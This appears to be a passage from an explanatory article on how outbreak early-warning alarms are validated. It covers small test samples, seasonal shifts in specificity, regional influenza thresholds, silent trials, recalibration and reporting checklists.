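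Sensitivity and specificity also don't reflect how large an outbreak becomes. If an outbreak means more than 125 admissions, then 130 and 1,300 admissions count as the same outcome, although a hospital could probably absorb the first and not the second. The weighted interval score (WIS) does take size into account. If two models gave median forecasts of 150 and 600 admissions and 640 people were admitted, both models would have raised the alarm, but the first forecast would have been wrong by 490 admissions and the second by 40.

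WIS cannot replace a count of false alarms. If the alarm threshold is between 120 and 130 admissions and 120 people are admitted, a forecast of 130 is closer than one of 100 but raises a false alarm.

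## Whether a validated alarm stays accurate in new places and years

An alarm with a measured sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% may not match those figures when a health department uses it in its own districts next winter. Researchers measured them in one place and period, on a population of a particular size, with the reporting system in use at the time. A change in any of these can change both figures, even if nobody alters the alarm.

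Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a city reports more than 100 cases in a week. The city reports 60 cases in ordinary weeks and 150 in outbreak weeks, so the alarm is always right. If the city halves its testing, outbreak weeks may show only 75 cases, and sensitivity falls from 100% to zero. If it instead doubles its testing, ordinary weeks may show 120 cases, and specificity falls to zero. Moving the alarm to a city twice as large would have the same effect as doubling the tests.

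A threshold in cases per 100,000 people would account for differences in city size, but specificity would still be lower in a small town, where chance alone can push the rate above the threshold.

### How many outbreaks a test needs

The original accuracy figures may also be far from the truth, because most tests contain few outbreaks. Walton, Poynton and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting the start week of respiratory syncytial virus outbreaks*, tried to predict when each winter's RSV outbreak would begin in Salt Lake County, Utah. Their model, a naive Bayes classifier, compares the weather of the past three weeks with the weather that preceded earlier outbreaks. Large and small RSV seasons alternate there, so they built a separate model for each. They had data on 12 large seasons and 11 small ones, and kept the last three of each for testing.

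The researchers tried all 255 combinations of eight weather measurements. For large seasons, the best models had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 100% up to two weeks ahead. But that sensitivity comes from detecting two of only three test outbreaks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%.

The specificity was measured on only 18 quiet weeks, the six before each outbreak. Even a perfect score on 18 weeks is compatible with a true specificity of 81%, or a false alarm about every five quiet weeks.

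Testing so many models also makes it more likely that at least one will score well by chance. An alarm that went off at random in 10% of weeks would have about a one in 255 chance of matching the best score. When predicting an outbreak in the coming week, 51 models matched it, far more than would be expected by chance if the models were unrelated. But they shared inputs and were tested on the same three outbreaks, so they tended to succeed or fail together.

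The results for small seasons were stranger, because the models did better further ahead. Only one model reached 67% sensitivity for the coming week, with 83% specificity, while six reached 67% sensitivity and 100% specificity two weeks further ahead. Walton and colleagues suggest that the virus spreads more slowly when many people are immune, which lengthens the delay between the weather and the outbreak. This is plausible, but three outbreaks are too few to rule out chance. Walton and colleagues planned to test the models on the next five years, which would add only two or three seasons of each type.

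A standard formula gives the approximate number of outbreaks a test needs:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

Here s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 outbreaks, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 138. A city with one outbreak a year would need 35 years to record the smaller number, and by then its population, laboratories and reporting rules would have changed.

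| Outbreaks detected | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 76% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

### Why weeks are not separate outbreaks

Researchers can make a small test look large by counting every week of an outbreak separately. Suppose an alarm is on in 32 of the 36 weeks of three outbreaks, each 12 weeks long. Treating the weeks as independent gives a sensitivity of 89% with a margin of error of about 10 points. But an alarm that works in one week of an outbreak will probably work in the next, because cases are still high. A common correction is:

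effective number of weeks = number of weeks / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of weeks in each outbreak, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two weeks of the same outbreak. If ρ is 0.5, the 36 weeks provide only as much information as 5.5 independent weeks, and the margin of error grows to about 26 points.

Testing an alarm in hundreds of districts cannot show how it performs in an unusual year if the test period contains no such year. Gupta and colleagues tested their alarm on every county in three US states, but only in September and October 2020, so the test covered one short stretch of one pandemic. Sanchez Tejeda and colleagues report that the retrospective test of EWARS, the dengue warning system, covered only 2012 and 2013, after five years of data had been used to fit the system to each municipality.

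### How specificity changes with the season

Specificity is easier to measure because quiet weeks are common, but an average over several years can hide large changes. In *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks*, Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues (2007) tested five standard detection methods on the last six years of a 12-year record of visits to a children's emergency department for respiratory complaints. The specificity of all five methods varied by month, and also by year, day of the week or both.

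With the methods set to an average specificity of 85%, four of the five gave the fewest false alarms in June and July and many more in winter. These four place the alarm threshold a fixed distance above the expected number of visits. But daily visits vary much more around that number in winter, so they cross the threshold by chance more often.

Suppose daily visits typically differ from the expected number by 8 in winter and 4 in summer, but the method assumes 6 all year. To reach a specificity of 95%, it sets the threshold about 10 visits above the expected number. If the variation follows a bell curve, the true specificity is 89% in winter and 99.3% in summer, so the average of 94% is wrong for both seasons. The department gets a false alarm about every nine days in winter and every five months in summer.

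Other errors came from the expected number of visits. Two methods ignored the day of the week and gave the most false alarms on Sundays, when the department was busy. Another modeled the seasons as a smooth wave, which could not follow the rise in visits during the spring allergy season, so its specificity dipped in May.

Wieland and colleagues fixed this by modelling the variation as well as the expected number. Their method first estimates expected visits from the long-term trend, the day of the year and the day of the week. It then squares the errors of those estimates and uses the same three factors to predict how large the errors will be. The threshold is:

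threshold = expected visits + λ × expected variation

The method sets λ so that visits fell below the day's threshold on the desired share of days in the past six years. In the example, the threshold would be about 13 visits above the expected number in winter and 7 above it in summer, for a specificity of 95% in both seasons. On the hospital data, specificity did not vary significantly by year, month or day of the week.

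At a specificity of about 97%, the new method also detected 58% of simulated outbreaks that added five patients a day for a week, compared with 36% to 42% for four of the older methods. The fifth older method, which assumes that visits follow a Poisson distribution, separated outbreaks from ordinary days about as well as the new one, so the new method's main advantage over it was steadier specificity.

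The study also found that the four methods with fixed distances seemed better at detecting outbreaks in winter, when noisier data should make detection harder. This was because their winter thresholds were too low, which also produced the extra false alarms. A department that looked only at sensitivity would have thought its alarm worked best in winter, when it was actually least selective.

The method has limits. It used six years of data, and Wieland and colleagues expect it to be less useful than simpler methods for rare diseases. Even when specificity is constant, some alarms are more believable than others, because outbreaks are more common at some times of year. But a department that knows its specificity can adjust it, for example by accepting more false alarms during a major public event.

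### Influenza thresholds around the world

Differences between regions can be larger than differences between seasons. Guan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Global region-specific influenza early warning by establishing an epidemic intensity threshold system*, used data from 167 countries, which the World Health Organization groups into 18 influenza zones. They set thresholds with the moving epidemic method, which divides past seasons into the weeks before, during and after the epidemic. They tested the results by leaving out one season at a time, recalculating the threshold and applying it to the missing season.

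In North America, Northern Europe, south-western Europe and North Africa, sensitivity and specificity were above 75% for all three measures of flu activity, and mostly above 90%. In Eastern Europe, East Asia and temperate South America, both were above 80% when the measure included laboratory tests, but only above 60% for the rate of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Performance was weakest in tropical and African zones where flu circulates all year or at irregular times.

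Part of the reason is poor data, since many of these zones test few patients. Better surveillance would not solve the whole problem, because the method assumes that each year has a distinct epidemic season, which much of the tropics lacks. Guan and colleagues also tried to predict the peak by adding the usual delay to the date of the alarm. In Southeast Asia, tropical South America, and Central America and the Caribbean, the predictions were generally more than ten weeks off.

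Even where the method normally worked, it was less accurate in unusual years. In 2018–19 or the 2019 season, alarms based on the share of positive flu tests came within two weeks of the epidemic's start in 14 of 15 zones. In the 2009–10 pandemic season, they did so in only 11. The alarm that season was eight weeks late in North Africa, seven weeks late in Oceania and 16 weeks early in Southeast Asia. Across all the seasons tested, the average difference between the alarm and the epidemic's start was only −0.11 weeks, because early and late alarms cancelled out.

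The sensitivity and specificity figures exclude the 2009–10 season and the seasons affected by COVID-19, so they describe ordinary years. The same method also helped define when each epidemic began, which probably improved the agreement. A zone can contain up to 25 countries, and a threshold based on their combined data may be too high for a country with little flu and too low for one with a lot. Guan and colleagues recommend adjusting the zone's threshold to local data before a country uses it.

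### Testing on later years and other populations

Researchers distinguish three kinds of validation. Internal validation tests a model on part of its development data, for example through cross-validation. Temporal validation uses later data from the same place, and geographic validation uses data from somewhere else. A health department that already uses an alarm most needs temporal validation, while one that wants to adopt an alarm developed elsewhere needs both temporal and geographic validation.

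*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026), an appraisal of 80 studies of AI and drug-resistant infections, notes that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI counts both temporal and geographic tests as "external". Temporal tests are weaker evidence that a model will work in a new place because the population stays largely the same. Of the 80 studies, 36 tested a model on external data. Seven others described a random split of a single dataset as external or independent, so a health department should check how a study tested its model before relying on either label.

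The RSV study shows how a model can learn a local pattern. Wind speed appeared in 94% of the best models for predicting large outbreaks in the coming week, but none of the three earlier publications that Walton and colleagues found on wind speed and RSV reported a link. They suggest that the link reflects conditions in the Salt Lake Valley, where still winter air often traps cold, polluted air near the ground. The same model might be useless on a windy coast. Walton and colleagues recommend retraining it on local weather before using it elsewhere, but the retrained model would need its own test.

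#### How often researchers run these tests

Reviews suggest that tests on other populations are uncommon, though they count these tests differently. Geffroy and colleagues found none among 81 studies of mosquito-borne disease. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Infectious Disease Surveillance, Diagnosis, and Prognosis* (Cheah, Vicente and Chan, 2025) reviewed 77 studies, 18 of them on surveillance, and concluded that most had not been validated in different groups of people. One dengue model for Malaysia had a specificity of 95% but a sensitivity of 14%, so it would have been a poor alarm even in Malaysia.

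*Machine Learning Used in Communicable Disease Control* (Birdi, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 209 studies. The researchers did not count how many studies tested their models on other populations, but they found that only 18 considered bias, such as poor data on rural areas or low-income groups, and 11 tried to reduce it. The search ended in July 2022 and 177 of the studies were about COVID-19, so most could use at most two and a half years of data on a single disease.

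Studies often lack even a test on later data. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* (2026) found that three of 19 studies forecasting disease in whole populations reported an explicit one. *From surveillance to intelligence* (2026), a review of machine learning for tracking drug resistance, classified the validation in 33 studies. Six used later data, eight used another site or country, and only two tested a model prospectively, on events that had not yet happened.

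#### How much accuracy falls

Evidence on how much accuracy models lose in new settings comes mostly from models that predict individual patients' outcomes, so it is only a rough guide for outbreak alarms. *Prognostic prediction of dengue hemorrhagic fever in pediatric patients* compared models from two Thai hospitals that followed the same protocols. At each hospital, models trained on its own patients did better than models trained at the other. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that the area under the ROC curve often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested intensive-care models on new groups of patients.

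A fall of 0.1 in the area under the ROC curve can make an alarm miss many more outbreak weeks. Suppose the alarm values for outbreak and quiet weeks follow two bell curves of equal width. At a specificity of 95%, an alarm with an area of 0.90 would detect 57% of outbreak weeks, and one with an area of 0.80 would detect 32%.

Predicting outcomes in later years can also be difficult. In *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026) trained models on patients with acute infections from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on patients from 2024. Performance was modest, and they concluded that the model was not ready for clinical use. Splitting the patients at random instead of by year might have made performance look better.

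Some papers acknowledge limits on how widely their findings apply. *Assessing dengue forecasting methods* lists its reliance on one city, Rio de Janeiro, as a limitation. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* (2026) cites a warning system with a sensitivity of 83.3%, a positive predictive value of 76.9% and a median lead of 9.3 days. It warns against assuming that these figures apply elsewhere, because they depend on the disease, the reporting system and the population covered.

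### Running an alarm silently

The most direct way to find out whether an alarm works in a new place is to run it there without acting on it. In this silent trial, the health department first fixes the threshold, the definition of an outbreak and how soon an outbreak must follow an alarm. The system then records its alarms from each week's incomplete data, while officials keep using their usual surveillance. After a year or more, researchers compare the alarms with what happened.

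A silent trial prevents developers from tuning the alarm to the test data. It also avoids the problem that Benitez-Valladares and colleagues faced in Mexico, where mosquito control may have prevented some of the predicted outbreaks. However, officials may not benefit from a correct warning during the trial. They could let an independent reviewer release an alarm in an emergency, but that would make the result harder to interpret.

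One year is usually enough to measure false alarms but not missed outbreaks. Suppose a one-year trial covers 100 districts, and 2% of the 5,200 district-weeks belong to outbreaks that last eight weeks each. The trial has more than 5,000 quiet weeks but only 13 outbreaks. If the alarm detects 12 of them, its measured sensitivity is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 99.8%. The interval should be wider if several of the outbreaks were part of the same epidemic.

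A successful silent trial shows that an alarm is accurate but doesn't show whether it leads to better decisions. *Molecular Public Health for Infectious Disease Prevention and Control* (2026) reports that much of the published evidence on AI early warning is still retrospective or local. For Ebola and related viruses, *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* (2026) found no prospective evidence that AI models improve public health decisions during an outbreak.

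### Monitoring and recalibration

Because conditions keep changing, a department also has to check an alarm after adopting it. A fall in specificity is fairly easy to notice. In 100 districts without outbreaks, an alarm with a specificity of 95% produces about 20 false alarms in four weeks, and one with a specificity of 90% produces about 40. A real epidemic would also increase the number of alarms, so staff still have to investigate them.

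A fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for years. Suppose an alarm's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, and the department decides to review the alarm if it misses at least two of the next five outbreaks. There is a 34% chance that the alarm will miss fewer than two and not be reviewed. With one outbreak a year, five years would have passed by then.

Recalibration adjusts an alarm's threshold or probabilities without rebuilding the model. Suppose a model's outbreak probabilities average 10%, but outbreaks occur in 20% of weeks. The average odds should be 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9, so a simple correction multiplies the odds in every forecast by 2.25. A forecast of 30% then becomes 49%.

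This correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help a model that no longer distinguishes outbreak weeks from quiet ones well. In the example with two bell curves, the department could move the threshold to restore a specificity of 95%, but sensitivity would still be 32%. Such a model needs new inputs or retraining.

Recalibration can also make an alarm worse if the recent data include an outbreak. The high counts may raise the threshold for what counts as abnormal, making the next outbreak harder to detect. Wieland and colleagues note that the training data must not contain the kind of outbreak the alarm is meant to detect. Their hospital records included ordinary winter flu, so they consider the method suitable for detecting an anthrax attack or an unusually large flu outbreak, but not for reliably detecting seasonal flu.

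### What reporting standards can do

Reporting standards help readers see which of these checks researchers carried out. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) introduced EPIFORGE 2020, a 19-item checklist developed with a panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts. Researchers who follow it state whether they made their forecasts in real time or afterwards, and describe and justify their validation. Under the accompanying guidance, they should also report how many models they considered at each stage, such as the 255 combinations in the RSV study. Researchers who publish their forecasts as data are also encouraged to provide a time-stamped version, so that others can confirm that the forecasts came before the outcome.

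The checklist also asks researchers to comment on whether their results apply to other populations, but does not require them to test this. Pollett and colleagues say that the guidelines cover how to report research, not how to do it. A study could follow every item and still have only three test outbreaks. Walton and colleagues were open about their small test, but this did not make their estimate of sensitivity more precise.

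TRIPOD+AI is a similar guideline for models that predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes, and a companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps reviewers judge whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. Cheah and colleagues found that researchers often do not follow the existing guidelines. Pollett and colleagues cite evidence that checklists have improved the reporting of other medical research, such as clinical trials. This is a good reason to use them, though it doesn't show that they make outbreak alarms more accurate.
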